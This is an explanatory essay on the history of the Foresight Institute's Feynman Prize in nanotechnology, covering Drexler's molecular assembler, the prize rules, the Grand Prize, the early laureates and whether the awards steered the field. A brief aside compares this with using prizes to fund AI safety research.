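# The Feynman Prize in nanotechnology and the use of prizes to steer AI safety research

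## The Feynman Prize and what it was meant to reward

The Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit, has awarded the Feynman Prize in Nanotechnology since 1993 for research on building things at the scale of atoms and molecules. The prize is named after the physicist Richard Feynman, who argued in a 1959 lecture, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", that the laws of physics do not forbid arranging matter atom by atom. The institute now gives two prizes each year, one for theory and one for experiment. It also offers a $250,000 Grand Prize to whoever first builds two specified nanoscale devices.

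The annual prizes are worth a few thousand dollars each, very little compared with the cost of running a laboratory. It is an open question whether the early awards influenced the direction of nanotechnology, though accounts of the field often credit them with doing so. The answer depends partly on what the founders were trying to bring about, which was much narrower than what most scientists now mean by nanotechnology.

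### Molecular manufacturing and the assembler

The founders' goal was molecular manufacturing, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler's proposal to build products with atomic precision using systems of programmable molecular machines. Drexler published the first version in a scientific journal in 1981. According to *California Dreamin'*, the historian McCray's essay on Californian technological enthusiasts, Drexler argued that chemists who can design protein molecules could make molecular devices, that those devices could make a second generation of machines, and that the later machines could build materials and devices to complex atomic specifications.

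*Engines of Creation* (1986) took the idea to general readers. In its updated edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2023) wrote that technology from flint chips to silicon chips has handled atoms in bulk, while the new kind would handle them individually, using a machine called an assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces Drexler's picture of the assembler as a box supporting a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape and converts it into mechanical signals that move the arm and change the tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in molecules, some to power the motors and others as building material. The arm moves each atom or group of atoms to the place the tape specifies, where a chemical reaction bonds it to the growing structure on contact. Drexler based the likely speed on fast enzymes, which can process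 almost a million molecules a second.

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in solution and react when they happen to meet in a suitable orientation. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule and push it against a chosen site, with the force supplying whatever energy the reaction needed. Making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically moving reactive molecules into place is called mechanosynthesis. Drexler did not think an assembler could make everything. Freitas and Merkle point out that the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in *Engines of Creation* only in a section heading, and that Drexler wrote elsewhere in the book that some possible structures would stay out of reach.

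A single arm would be too slow to make anything a person could pick up. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an arm placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to assemble one gram. Useful output would require enormous numbers of arms, and Drexler proposed having the machines build copies of themselves. This made it very important to his plan that an assembler be general-purpose, able to make more assemblers as well as other products.

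Drexler (1992) made the technical case in a second book, *Nanosystems*, which modelled molecules as mechanical parts and examined what might stop them from working, including quantum uncertainty, damage, energy loss and the vibration of atoms caused by heat. Vibration is a serious problem for a very small arm because it can bend the arm and bring reactive parts together in the wrong place. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler proposed making the arms short and thick, and so very stiff. *Nanosystems* also contains a design for a minimal assembler. Freitas and Merkle report that it would have about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and would take up as much space as a cube roughly 100 nanometres (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre) on a side. It could tolerate one error in every 100 million operations, whereas Drexler expected mature systems to make one in 10¹⁵.

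Nobody could build any of this in 1992. Drexler called the design of things that existing tools cannot make "exploratory engineering", and McCray notes that computer modelling became the main alternative way to provide a proof of concept. This helps explain why the Feynman Prize has included theory from the beginning.

### Two senses of "nanotechnology"

*Engines of Creation* uses "nanotechnology" as a synonym for molecular technology, which builds things atom by atom. For a while it looked as if other scientists might adopt that usage. In the newsletter that announced its first prize, the Foresight Institute (1993) noted with some satisfaction that Richard Smalley, a prominent chemist at Rice University, seemed to use the word the same way. But Smalley's examples of what nanotechnology might deliver included stronger cables and lighter, faster-charging batteries, which better materials could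 in principle provide without anyone building an assembler.

The broad sense of nanotechnology is now the usual one, covering any research or engineering at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. The US government's funding programme, which President Clinton announced in 2000, helped to establish that meaning. It includes carbon nanotubes, the scanning tunnelling microscope (which can image and move single atoms) and DNA origami, the folding of DNA strands into designed shapes. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy counts all of these as nanotechnology but not as atomically precise manufacturing, because none allows the programmable manufacture of objects large enough to see.

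This matters for any claim that the prize influenced "nanotechnology", because an award could raise the profile of nanoscale science in general without bringing an assembler any closer. By the founders' standard, that would be at best a partial success.

### The Foresight Institute

Drexler and Christine Peterson, who were then married, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* came out. Both had been active in the space-colony movement. According to McCray, they recruited their first members from it and learned from its organisations, including what to avoid. James Bennett, a space entrepreneur who helped launch Foresight, recalled wanting a nonprofit that dealt with ideas and was less like a mass movement. Foresight's money came from Silicon Valley. Early donors included Mitch Kapor, co-founder of the software company Lotus, and programmers who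 had made two or three million dollars when their employers went public and donated a few thousand of it.

The Foresight Institute (2003) described its purpose as preparing society for the impact of molecular nanotechnology. Its founders expected the technology to arrive and wanted people to get the benefits and avoid the dangers. Foresight was an unusual body to run a scientific prize because it was promoting one particular proposal, whose author was also its chairman, whereas learned societies mostly honour work across an established discipline. By the early 1990s he was controversial, partly because of the publicity and partly because he did no conventional laboratory research. A prize that respected scientists were willing to judge and others to accept had obvious attractions for Foresight.

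### The annual prizes

The idea gained support among people attending Foresight's 1992 conference. Two members, Marc Arnold and Ted Kaehler, helped found and fund the prize, and they presented the first one in October 1993 to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology. The $5,000 award was for the researcher whose recent work had done the most to advance molecular nanotechnology.

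The Foresight Institute openly aimed the prize at young researchers "in order to encourage their entry into the field", and kept the entry requirements low. Entrants could qualify with an approved thesis, even a bachelor's thesis, or with a paper that a refereed journal had published or accepted. Organisers sent posters to laboratories where they thought candidates might be working and advertised on the Internet, which they credited with bringing in submissions from outside the United States.

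The prize was open to work on scanning probe microscopy, protein engineering, supramolecular chemistry (the study of structures that several molecules form together), molecular modelling, natural molecular machines such as the ribosome, and the design of artificial ones. But the rules required judges to give special consideration to submissions "clearly leading toward the construction of a general-purpose molecular assembler", and they referred applicants who wanted to know more about the field to *Nanosystems*. A chemist could therefore win without any interest in Drexler's programme, but sharing it was an advantage.

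The first selection committee had eleven members, including Drexler and three people with ties to his circle. Ralph Merkle, who led a computational nanotechnology project at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, advised the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow. Marvin Minsky, the artificial-intelligence pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineer at Dartmouth College, were both advisers to Foresight, and Minsky had supervised Drexler's doctorate. Foresight listed no such connection for the other seven. They were the protein scientists Jane Richardson and Tracy Handel, the molecular-electronics researcher Robert Birge, the Swedish university chancellor Stig Hagstrom, Masakazu Aono and Hiroyuki Sasabe of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and Kary Mullis, who invented a standard method for copying DNA and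 won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry on the morning of the ceremony.

Foresight gave a single prize again in 1995, to the chemist Nadrian Seeman. From 1997 it gave two prizes every year, one for theory and one for experiment. A changing committee of former winners and other academics took over most of the selection. Foresight's 2005 rules called for a past winner to chair the committee, and Merkle, who shared the 1998 theory prize, chaired it in a later year. Researchers could enter their own work or nominate a colleague.

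The later rules stated the aim more directly than those of 1993. The prize was for the researchers whose recent work had done most for "Feynman's goal for nanotechnology: molecular manufacturing", by which the rules meant using systems of molecular machines to build things with atomic precision. This was really Drexler's goal, though the rules attributed it to Feynman. Feynman did talk about manoeuvring atoms, but McCray points out that he never did research of this kind, and that his lecture had faded into obscurity until interest in nanotechnology revived it about two decades later. The emphasis on youth moved to a separate student award, now worth $1,000.

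The prize money has gone up and down:

| Year | Annual or biennial prizes | Amount of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | One | $5,000 |
| 1995 | One | $10,000 (disputed) |
| 1997–2003 | Theory and experiment | $5,000 |
| 2004–2005 | Theory and experiment | $10,000 |
| Current rules | Theory and experiment | $5,000 |

*NYU Chemist Nadrian Seeman Wins Feynman Prize*, from the online science-news service UniSci, puts the 1995 cash award at $10,000. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prize Finalists announced* (2004) seems to conflict with this, because it describes $10,000 as twice the size of previous prizes. They could both be right if Foresight split one $10,000 prize in half in 1997 and its staff later remembered only the halves, but this is a guess. UniSci's figure is probably more reliable because its article appeared within a few months of the ceremony.

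Foresight's president at the time, Scott Mize, gave two reasons for increasing the prizes in 2004. He wanted them to "play an even greater role in motivating research" on molecular machine systems, and, as Semiconductor Digest's *Diamandis to chair Feynman Grand Prize committee* (2004) reported, the old sums had lost value. But the current rules in the Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* have returned the prizes to $5,000 a category, which buys much less than it did in 1993.

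### The Grand Prize

The annual awards are recognition prizes, which reward work that somebody has already done. The Feynman Grand Prize is an inducement prize, a reward that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever meets a stated goal. Freitas and Merkle date its creation to November 1995, while one of Foresight's own pages gives 1996. Most of the money came from Arnold and from James Von Ehr, the founder of the nanotechnology company Zyvex. To win, an individual or group must build both of the following:

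| | Robotic arm | Computing device |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Fits inside a 100-nanometre cube | Fits inside a 50-nanometre cube |
| Task | Moves to a directed sequence of positions anywhere within a 50-nanometre cube | Adds any two 8-bit binary numbers, ignoring overflow |
| Performance | Accurate to 0.1 nanometre; at least 1,000 accurate movements a second for 60 seconds | Gives its answer as a pattern of nanometre-scale bumps on an atomically precise, level surface |
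| Copies for the judges | At least 32 | At least 32 |

An accuracy of 0.1 nanometre is about half the width of a carbon atom. The adder needs 94 logic gates if its builder uses only the simplest types. Input signals may be electrical, optical, acoustic, chemical or mechanical. Judges may destroy the copies while testing them. Neither device has to reproduce itself.

The two devices correspond to the working parts of an assembler, an arm to place the atoms and a computer to direct it. The arm's 100-nanometre limit is the size of the minimal assembler in *Nanosystems*. There was also a case for demanding working hardware. Tom McKendree, an engineering student who toured Japanese laboratories in 1993, reported in Foresight's newsletter that researchers there repeatedly said they would take molecular nanotechnology seriously once somebody had built one of the components that Drexler and others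 had modelled. McKendree thought this was an unwise way to decide, but concluded that a demonstration could have an effect well beyond its technical merit.

Feynman had offered prizes himself. At the end of the 1959 lecture he promised $1,000 to the first person to shrink a page of a book to 1/25,000 of its size in each direction, so that an electron microscope could read it. A second prize went within a year to William McLellan, who built a tiny electric motor. Nobody won the prize for the page until 1985, when Tom Newman, a graduate student, wrote out the opening page of *A Tale of Two Cities* with a beam of electrons. Newman's supervisor explained in a letter in Physics Today's *Feynman’s incentive prizes* that the US Army Research Laboratory had paid for the work, since prize money seldom covers the cost of winning it, but the offer still gave people a reason to try.

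In practice, the line between inducement and recognition prizes is blurred. In *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests*, Windham classes both the annual Feynman awards and the Grand Prize as inducement prizes. This makes some sense for the annual awards, because Foresight invited entries, picked the best of each round, and planned to end the series once somebody won the Grand Prize. Windham also notes that many sponsors of recognition prizes hope to do more than honour past achievements, for example by drawing young people into science.

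### How a small prize could steer a field

Peterson said in 2004 that Foresight's goal was "to steer the development of molecular nanotechnology". Steering here means changing which problems researchers work on, which is difficult to judge because it requires a comparison with what they would have done without the prize. If a laureate would have done the same research anyway, the prize has honoured it without steering anyone, even if the research proves important.

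Five thousand dollars does not pay for a research programme, so any steering has to be indirect. A prize can draw the attention of scientists, journalists and the public to a topic they would otherwise have missed. The Lasker Awards in medicine explicitly aim to do this, as Windham notes, and use the publicity to build support for medical research. But a prize does not always attract attention. Foresight and New York University both publicised Seeman's award in 1995, yet UniSci found little media coverage of it.

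A prize can also draw new people into a subject. The 1993 rules were meant to do this. It is the most direct form of steering, because a student choosing a thesis topic can change subjects more easily than a professor who runs a laboratory.

Prizes may also reassure government agencies and investors who might hesitate to back an idea that sounds like science fiction, because a respectable jury and respectable winners can make the idea look safer. McCray describes a similar effect, saying that for several years the Feynman prizes let Foresight provide a bridge between mainstream research and exploratory engineering. A participant in a 1996 online discussion of the Grand Prize was more sceptical, writing that a prize shows that some group cares enough about a goal to put money behind it. The participant thought this might lend the goal a little credibility with financiers and get a few more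 people thinking about it, but would do little to enable them to act on their ideas.

Steering becomes distortion when it moves effort away from more important problems, for instance towards those that are easier to judge. The programmer Hal Finney raised this worry in the same discussion. In *Feynman Grand Prize comments*, Finney (1996) wrote that requiring the adder to print its answer in bumps would disqualify an all-electronic adder of the right size, even though Drexler had never claimed that mechanical computers would prove the best kind. Finney also thought the prize was based on the assumption that progress would come through probe microscopes, which offer fine control but make very little product. Biotechnology seemed to him at least as promising a route, because it could yield useful quantities from the start.

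The sceptical participant defended the bumps, arguing that an assembler needs mechanical signals to drive it and that a prize for better electronics might even weaken the incentive to develop molecular manufacturing. The underlying disagreement between the two was about which problem mattered most, and without some view on that, nobody can tell whether a prize is distorting research or steering it well.

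Funders of AI safety research face the same difficulty. This research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by making them pursue what people intend. Prizes appeal to funders because they can pay for a result without choosing in advance who will produce it, and because an open competition may attract people from outside the field. But a safe AI system is much harder to define than an adder that fits inside a 50-nanometre cube.

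## The case that the early awards shaped nanotechnology

Most claims for the prize's influence rest on timing. Foresight gave the first award in 1993, when nanotechnology was barely recognised as a field. The argument is that such an early prize made more people aware of the subject and influenced its direction. The usual references are three works on broader subjects. *Toward a New Dimension* (2014), by Anne Marcovich and Terry Shinn, is a book about scientists' exploration of the nanoscale. Clayton Stallbaumer's *From Longitude to Altitude* (2006) is a law-journal article on inducement prizes as public policy tools, so it is more relevant to the Grand Prize than to the annual awards. David Berube's *Nano-Hype* is about the publicity surrounding nanotechnology.

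Shinn and Marcovich had explained their thinking five years before their book, in *Padrões sociointelectuais da pesquisa em nanoescala* (2009). They credited Drexler's books, organisations, lobbying and testimony to government committees with a significant but not decisive part in winning public money for nanoscale research, and called the prize a key element of his strategy. If they are right, the prize could have shaped the field by influencing officials, even if it persuaded no chemists to change projects. A small shift in officials' opinion at the time might have moved a lot of money.

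However, they give no example of a grant, policy or research project that resulted from a prize. They attribute the field's rapid growth mainly to government programmes and list five other causes, including new microscopes and faster computers, but not the prize. Most of the laureates they interviewed had never been involved with Foresight or Drexler's vision.

| Year | Category | Winners | Honoured work |
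|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Single prize | Charles Musgrave, California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | Computer model of a tool for removing hydrogen atoms |
| 1995 | Single prize | Nadrian Seeman, New York University | Three-dimensional objects made of DNA |
| 1997 | Theory | Eleven researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center | Simulated machine parts made from carbon nanotubes |
| 1997 | Experiment | James Gimzewski and Reto Schlittler, IBM Zurich; Christian Joachim, French National Centre for Scientific Research | Moving single molecules with a scanning probe |
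| 1998 | Theory | Ralph Merkle, Zyvex; Stephen Walch, NASA Ames | Modelled tools for building diamond |
| 1998 | Experiment | M. Reza Ghadiri, Scripps Research Institute | Molecules that assemble themselves |

### How the hydrogen abstraction tool would work

Musgrave's work dealt with a basic problem in building diamond atom by atom. Hydrogen atoms usually occupy the spare bonds of the carbon atoms at a diamond's surface. They keep the surface stable but leave nowhere to attach more carbon, so a builder would first have to pull off one chosen hydrogen atom without disturbing its neighbours.

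*Theoretical studies of a hydrogen abstraction tool for nanotechnology* (1991) proposed removing a chosen hydrogen atom from a surface with a tip made of two carbon atoms joined by a triple bond. One carbon attaches to a handle. The other is missing its usual hydrogen atom, so it has an unpaired electron and is extremely reactive. The tip would need a vacuum because in air it would react with the first molecule it touched. The operator would lower the tip over the hydrogen atom until the hydrogen came away from the surface and bonded to the tip. Lifting the tip would then leave a bare carbon atom where a second tool could attach something.

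The hydrogen moves to the tip because carbon holds hydrogen more tightly in some molecules than in others. The tip is essentially acetylene with one hydrogen missing, and the carbon-hydrogen bond in acetylene is unusually strong. The table gives approximate bond energies, in kilocalories per mole, for the five molecules that the 1991 paper examined.

| Molecule losing the hydrogen | Energy to break the bond | Energy released when the tip takes the hydrogen |
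|---|---|---|
| Isobutane (weakest bond) | 96 | 37 |
| Hydrogen gas | 104 | 29 |
| Methane | 105 | 28 |
| Benzene | 113 | 20 |
| Acetylene | 133 | 0 |

Isobutane matters most here because chemists use it as a small model of a diamond surface. One of its carbon atoms is bonded to three other carbons and one hydrogen, like the atoms on one common face of a diamond crystal.

A reaction that releases energy may still need some energy to start, which chemists call its barrier. Musgrave and colleagues estimated the barriers with quantum-mechanical calculations. They found no barrier for isobutane, and one below 7.7 kilocalories per mole for every other molecule except acetylene, where the hydrogen would only exchange one bond for an identical one. They concluded that the ordinary vibration of atoms at room temperature should provide enough energy. A rough calculation supports this. At a barrier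 of 7.7, about one attempt in 440,000 would have the necessary energy, but atoms in a molecule vibrate around ten trillion times a second, so the transfer would take well under a microsecond, which is fast enough for an arm placing a million atoms a second. Temelso, Sherrill and colleagues (2006) later studied reactions of this kind with more accurate methods in *High-level ab initio studies of hydrogen abstraction from prototype hydrocarbon systems*.

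The tool must be recharged after each use because the hydrogen it captures is held by the strongest bond in the table. The Foresight Institute's *Modeling the recharging of used hydrogen abstraction tool* describes a later study by Robert Freitas and colleagues in Russia, who worked out the paths other tools could take to approach and recharge it. All of this work was done by calculation, and nobody had built the tool when Musgrave won for showing that it should work.

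### A judge among the authors

Ralph Merkle, one of the eleven judges in 1993, was a co-author of the 1991 paper. A Foresight Institute bibliography lists its authors as Musgrave, Jason Perry, Merkle and William Goddard, Musgrave's supervisor at Caltech. When the institute announced the award, it named Merkle as a judge but did not mention the joint paper or say whether he had stood aside when the committee discussed it.

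Most scientific prizes would treat this as a serious conflict of interest. That does not mean the work was weak. A journal had published it, it fitted the rules closely, and ten other people sat on the committee. Chemists elsewhere were also interested in the problem, and Michael Page and Donald Brenner published their own study of hydrogen abstraction from diamond in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* the same year. But the 1993 prize mostly expressed the priorities of the people who had set it up. It is hard to see this first award as an independent endorsement of Drexler's programme, because Merkle was already working on the tool, Drexler was on the committee too, and the rules favoured work leading towards an assembler.

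In addition, Musgrave did the calculation two years before the prize existed. If anybody steered the student towards mechanosynthesis, it was probably Merkle and Goddard, by collaborating on the problem. The award could only have influenced what Musgrave did next, or other people who heard about it.

### The theory awards

The 1998 theory award went to work on the step after the hydrogen tool has left a bare carbon atom on the surface, which is adding new carbon there. Walch and Merkle modelled several carbon-carrying tips against one face of a diamond crystal. One was unsuitable for adding a single carbon atom. Another could deposit a pair of carbon atoms as a bridge across the surface, through steps that released energy overall, and a different tip could then add a third carbon to the bridge. If the operator cleared another site nearby, the three-carbon chain could bend over and bond to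 the surface there too, with only a small energy barrier.

The NASA team that won in 1997 worked on a larger scale, with moving parts. One of its simulations tested gears that nobody knew how to make. Two carbon nanotubes (sheets of carbon atoms rolled into cylinders) served as shafts, with small ring-shaped molecules bonded around them as teeth. The researchers turned one tube to see whether its teeth would drive the other. The gears worked up to speeds of 50 to 100 billion revolutions a second. At higher speeds the teeth slipped but did not break, so slowing the gears would get them working again.

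These three awards are the best evidence that Foresight chose its own direction for the prize. It first honoured a tool for clearing a site on diamond, then simulated gears of the kind such tools might eventually help build, and then tools for filling the site. It is hard to imagine an established chemistry prize going to simulated gears in 1997. If the prize rewarded work that other institutions ignored, it had a better chance of changing what researchers did than a prize for work that was already widely recognised.

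Some evidence suggests that the approach spread. By Shinn and Marcovich's count, half of the 26 leading winners up to 2007 won for discoveries based on computer simulation. They think simulation became so important partly because Drexler and Merkle pushed for it, but they also credit faster computers and better software, which would have encouraged simulation anyway. Their account of the theory work needs some care, because they describe the hydrogen abstraction tool as a possible source of clean fuel, but it was meant to prepare surfaces for building.

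But the early theory winners were also a close group. Two of Musgrave's three co-authors went on to win the theory prize, Merkle in 1998 and Goddard in 1999. Walch worked at NASA Ames, whose team had won the year before. The prize may have helped keep together a small research community that would otherwise have broken up, which would be a real achievement in a young subject. The list of winners would look much the same, though, if the community had been giving prizes to itself.

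### The experimental awards

The experimental winners had less in common with Drexler. Seeman, who won in 1995, was a crystallographer who disliked the trial and error involved in getting molecules to crystallise. In his memoir, *The Crystallographic Roots of DNA Nanotechnology* (2014), Seeman described sitting in a campus pub in 1980 and thinking of a woodcut by M. C. Escher in which fish fill space in regular rows. Each fish has a head, a tail and four fins, so it resembles a junction with six arms. Seeman realised that he might be able to design DNA junctions of that shape to link up into a crystal.

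Natural DNA can form branched junctions, but the branch point slides along because the sequences on the different arms match one another. Seeman fixed the branch in place by using synthetic DNA with sequences that did not match in this way. To join pieces, Seeman left a short single strand sticking out at the end of an arm, where it would bind only to a strand with the complementary sequence. A student, Junghuei Chen, used these methods to build a cube-like molecule in 1990. Drexler presented the prize five years later and, in remarks quoted by UniSci, called the method "the first systematic way of designing and building large three-dimensional molecular objects".

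That was a good reason for an institute interested in molecular manufacturing to honour Seeman, but he had chosen the topic thirteen years before the first Feynman Prize. He did so at considerable risk, four years into a five-year university post. By 1995 the National Institutes of Health and the US Navy's research office were funding the work, so a $10,000 prize was very unlikely to determine whether it continued.

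The 1997 award to the IBM Zurich group and Joachim came closer to Drexler's idea of moving molecules into place. A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface and measures a tiny electric current that changes steeply with distance. The tip can also push atoms and molecules. IBM researchers in California had spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms in 1989, but they had to work close to absolute zero to stop the atoms drifting. In 1996 the Zurich group and Joachim pushed single molecules across a copper surface at room temperature. They had attached four bulky chemical groups to each molecule, which held it to the copper firmly enough to prevent drifting but loosely enough for the tip to slide it.

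An assembler would need that kind of control, but it would also have to make bonds, which pushing alone does not do. Gimzewski did not share Drexler's habit of describing molecules as machine parts. The group also observed a rotating object that soon became known as an "atomic wheel", but he told Shinn that it had almost nothing to do with a wheel and that such analogies hindered understanding.

Ghadiri, who won in 1998, took the opposite approach and let molecules arrange themselves. In 1993 Ghadiri's group made flat rings of amino acids, alternating between left-handed and right-handed forms so that the side chains pointed outwards. This left the faces of each ring free to bond to the rings above and below, and in the right conditions the rings stacked into tubes less than a nanometre wide on the inside. Self-assembly of this kind might one day supply parts for an assembler. It is also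 an alternative to the assembler, because chemists have less need of a robot arm to position molecules that arrange themselves.

The judges backed several quite different approaches. This was sensible when nobody knew which would succeed, and it probably made the prize more respectable among chemists. It also weakens the argument that the awards influenced the field. A prize that supports both positional control and self-assembly will have honoured the right people whichever approach succeeds, and its sponsor can later cite that success as evidence of foresight.

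### What the winners have said

The prize was more likely to affect Musgrave's career than any other early winner's, because Musgrave, the first laureate, was still a student. Foresight said in its announcement that Musgrave would soon finish at Caltech and was interested in discussing research relevant to nanotechnology, which in effect introduced Musgrave to possible employers and collaborators. By 1999, six years after the award, Musgrave had an academic post in Stanford's chemical engineering department and a NASA Ames grant for closely related research on reactions for making diamond and silicon. This is about what the prize's founders would have wanted.

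It is unclear whether the prize had anything to do with the grant. In a letter to NASA's Meyya Meyyappan, Musgrave (1999) enclosed a report on the project and mentioned work that had continued after the funding stopped at the end of 1998. NASA had since ended the project. Musgrave did not connect the grant with the prize in the letter, and NASA Ames had its own reasons to be interested, since its computational nanotechnology team worked on similar problems. A Caltech doctorate under Goddard would also have been a strong qualification even without the prize.

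Donald Brenner, who won the theory prize in 2002, said when accepting it that his interest had come from reading descriptions of nanoscale interactions and realising that they could be modelled, UPI reported. He said that researchers like him had not entered the field to make a big change or bring in a lot of funding, and compared the work to stamp collecting. This gives some support to the idea that writing about the nanoscale drew people in, but it does not help the case for the prize, because Brenner had been studying hydrogen abstraction from diamond since at least 1991.

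Many of the people who moved into DNA nanotechnology came from DNA computing, according to Seeman, so the field's growth after Seeman's 1995 Feynman Prize is weaker evidence of the award's influence than it first appears. Seeman was alone in the field at the beginning, and by 2008 about two dozen university laboratories were doing the same kind of work. In the spring of 1995, months before the prize, Seeman met Erik Winfree and Paul Rothemund at the first meeting on computing with DNA. Winfree had the idea of using Seeman's branched molecules to carry out computations. Seeman suggested a stiffer type of molecule, and their collaboration produced the first two-dimensional DNA crystals. Winfree and Rothemund won Feynman Prizes of their own in 2006, more than a decade after they had entered the field through DNA computing.

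The memoir does not mention the Feynman Prize. This should not count for much, because the memoir is a short piece about crystallography and does not discuss the more prestigious Kavli Prize, which Seeman won in 2010, either. People may also prefer to attribute their choices to curiosity, and laureates may not know why a committee approved a grant. Still, if the early prizes had often changed careers, somebody would probably have described it, and none of these accounts includes a job, a grant or a choice of topic that depended on winning.

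Drexler does not seem to have expected the money to be much of a motive. The Foresight Institute's prize page quotes him as saying that the rewards of a major breakthrough would be far greater than the prize. Foresight could offer an audience instead. By 2004 its award banquet was attracting more than 200 scientists and others interested in nanotechnology, according to Foresight's *Feynman Prize Banquet*. Some of them may well have met future colleagues or funders there. This is a plausible way for a small prize to have an effect, but such meetings would leave little evidence, and the attendance figure comes from well after the early awards.

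### The Nobel record

In *Feynman Prizes Winners 2025* (2025), the Foresight Institute claimed a different kind of success, a strong record of anticipating Nobel laureates, and gave two examples. The British chemist Fraser Stoddart won the experimental Feynman Prize in 2007 and a Nobel in 2016. David Baker, a protein scientist at the University of Washington, won the theory prize in 2004 and a Nobel in 2024.

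Both were good choices, and the choice of Baker was impressive. Baker and Brian Kuhlman shared the 2004 prize for RosettaDesign, a program that searches for a sequence of amino acids that will fold into a desired shape. They and their colleagues had used such methods to design a protein with a structure unknown in nature. They published it in 2003, and Foresight recognized its importance within a year.

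But the Feynman Prizes could not have caused the work that won Baker and Stoddart their Nobels, because it was done before the prizes were awarded. The Nobel committee traced Baker's achievement to the 2003 protein and Stoddart's to a molecular ring, made in 1991, that could move along a molecular axle. A Feynman Prize might have added to the winner's reputation and so made a Nobel slightly more likely, but Stoddart was already one of the best-known chemists in the world by 2007.

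Stoddart shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Jean-Pierre Sauvage and Ben Feringa, who had also spent years building molecular machines. Foresight did not honour Feringa until 2025, and Sauvage was not among its laureates up to then. Shinn and Marcovich counted 46 Feynman Prize winners by the time of their study. Two future Nobel laureates out of 46 is far more than one would get by picking chemists at random, but Foresight was choosing among people who had already done notable work.

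The dates also make these Nobels harder to use as evidence about the early awards, because Foresight honoured Baker and Stoddart after the US government had begun its nanotechnology programme. The Nobel committee also did not reward progress towards the "ultimate goal of atomically-precise manufacturing", as the Foresight Institute (2007) put it in the year of Stoddart's Feynman Prize. Stoddart's rings and Baker's proteins might eventually serve that goal, but the committee recognised them as chemistry, and chemists had plenty of reasons to pursue both without wanting to build an assembler.

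## The case that the prize followed the field

A sceptic can explain the prize's good record without assuming that it influenced research. Nanoscale research was growing quickly by the late 1990s, largely for reasons unrelated to Foresight, and a committee looking for the best recent work each year would mostly find people who were already succeeding. On this account, the list of laureates is a fair guide to what was going well in nanoscience, but the same research would have happened without the prize.

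### What the laureates thought of Drexler's programme

Shinn and Marcovich collected the most direct evidence for this view. Of the 46 winners up to 2007, they gathered data on 22 leading scientists and interviewed 12, along with Peterson, who ran the prize programme. Most of the laureates they spoke to had never been involved with Foresight, and many knew little about Drexler's vision or did not seem interested in it. Similarly, a reporter for MIT Technology Review noticed that enthusiasts and working researchers at a nanotechnology conference seemed largely oblivious to each other's ideas.

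The laureates' aims also often differed from Drexler's. He thought as an engineer and cared about a material's properties mainly when they affected how a machine would work. Many of the laureates wanted to know how matter behaves at the nanoscale, and were most interested when it did something unexpected. Uzi Landman, a physicist at Georgia Tech who won the theory prize in 2000, had simulated what happens when a nickel tip touches a piece of gold and slowly pulls away. The gold atoms clung to one another and stretched into an extremely thin wire, although classical theory implied that the metals would just separate. Laboratory experiments later confirmed the result. Landman told Shinn that the wire mattered less than the evidence it gave of forces that physicists had not seen at larger scales.

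Shinn and Marcovich did find one resemblance between the laureates and Drexler, who all thought of the nanoscale as a new world to explore. They called this a weak and considerably redefined echo of Drexler's ideals.

Foresight's way of choosing winners may help explain the distance. Mainstream chemists and physicists who had won could join the committee and help choose later winners, and they probably favoured the kind of work they admired. This would have made the prize more credible among scientists but less useful for promoting assemblers.

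The interviews cannot rule out every kind of influence. Most winners were already well established when Foresight honoured them, so they were the people least likely to change their plans because of a prize. Shinn and Marcovich did not interview students who might have chosen a thesis topic after hearing about an award, or officials who might have taken the subject more seriously because of one. But the study shows that Foresight could honour scientists without winning them over to its goal.

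### The awards from 1999 to 2004

The first theory prizes went to people modelling tools and parts for molecular machines. From 1999, the winners' subjects looked much more like the rest of nanoscience.

| Year | Theory | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | William Goddard, Tahir Cagin and Yue Qi, Caltech: models of molecular machines | Phaedon Avouris, IBM: electronic devices made from carbon nanotubes |
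| 2000 | Uzi Landman, Georgia Tech: simulations of nanoscale materials | Stanley Williams and Philip Kuekes, HP Labs; James Heath, University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA): a molecular switch |
| 2001 | Mark Ratner, Northwestern University: theory of molecular electronics | Charles Lieber, Harvard University: nanotubes and nanowires |
| 2002 | Donald Brenner, North Carolina State University: models of machines a few molecules in size | Chad Mirkin, Northwestern University: nanoparticles that detect DNA |
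| 2003 | Marvin Cohen and Steven Louie, University of California, Berkeley: predictions of how nanotubes behave | Carlo Montemagno, UCLA: biological motors in artificial devices |
| 2004 | David Baker, University of Washington; Brian Kuhlman, University of North Carolina: protein design | Homme Hellinga, Duke University: protein design |

The Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prize 2004 Nominations due June 30* (2004) still described the award as recognising progress towards molecular manufacturing, but much of the work on the list had other purposes. Williams, Kuekes and Heath wanted to build computer memory from molecules. Their switch was a step towards complete memory chips about a hundred nanometres wide, smaller than a bacterium, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prize in Nanotechnology Won by Georgia Tech, HP Labs, UCLA* (2000). A computer company had reason to fund this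 work even if nobody ever built an assembler.

UPI reported that Mirkin won the prize for using gold and silver particles to detect a handful of DNA molecules much faster than existing medical tests could. His laboratory had also turned the atomic force microscope, an instrument that scans a surface with a very fine tip, into a kind of pen that draws lines of molecules. He was already director of Northwestern's nanotechnology institute when he won. In 2008 he told Shinn that he had founded 15 companies in the previous five years.

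Cohen and Louie worked the opposite way, using quantum theory and the atomic numbers of the elements to calculate how a material would behave. After other scientists discovered carbon nanotubes by experiment, the Berkeley group predicted that boron nitride would form tubes too. Experimenters made such tubes within about a year, in the mid-1990s, and Cohen and Louie won the Feynman Prize in 2003.

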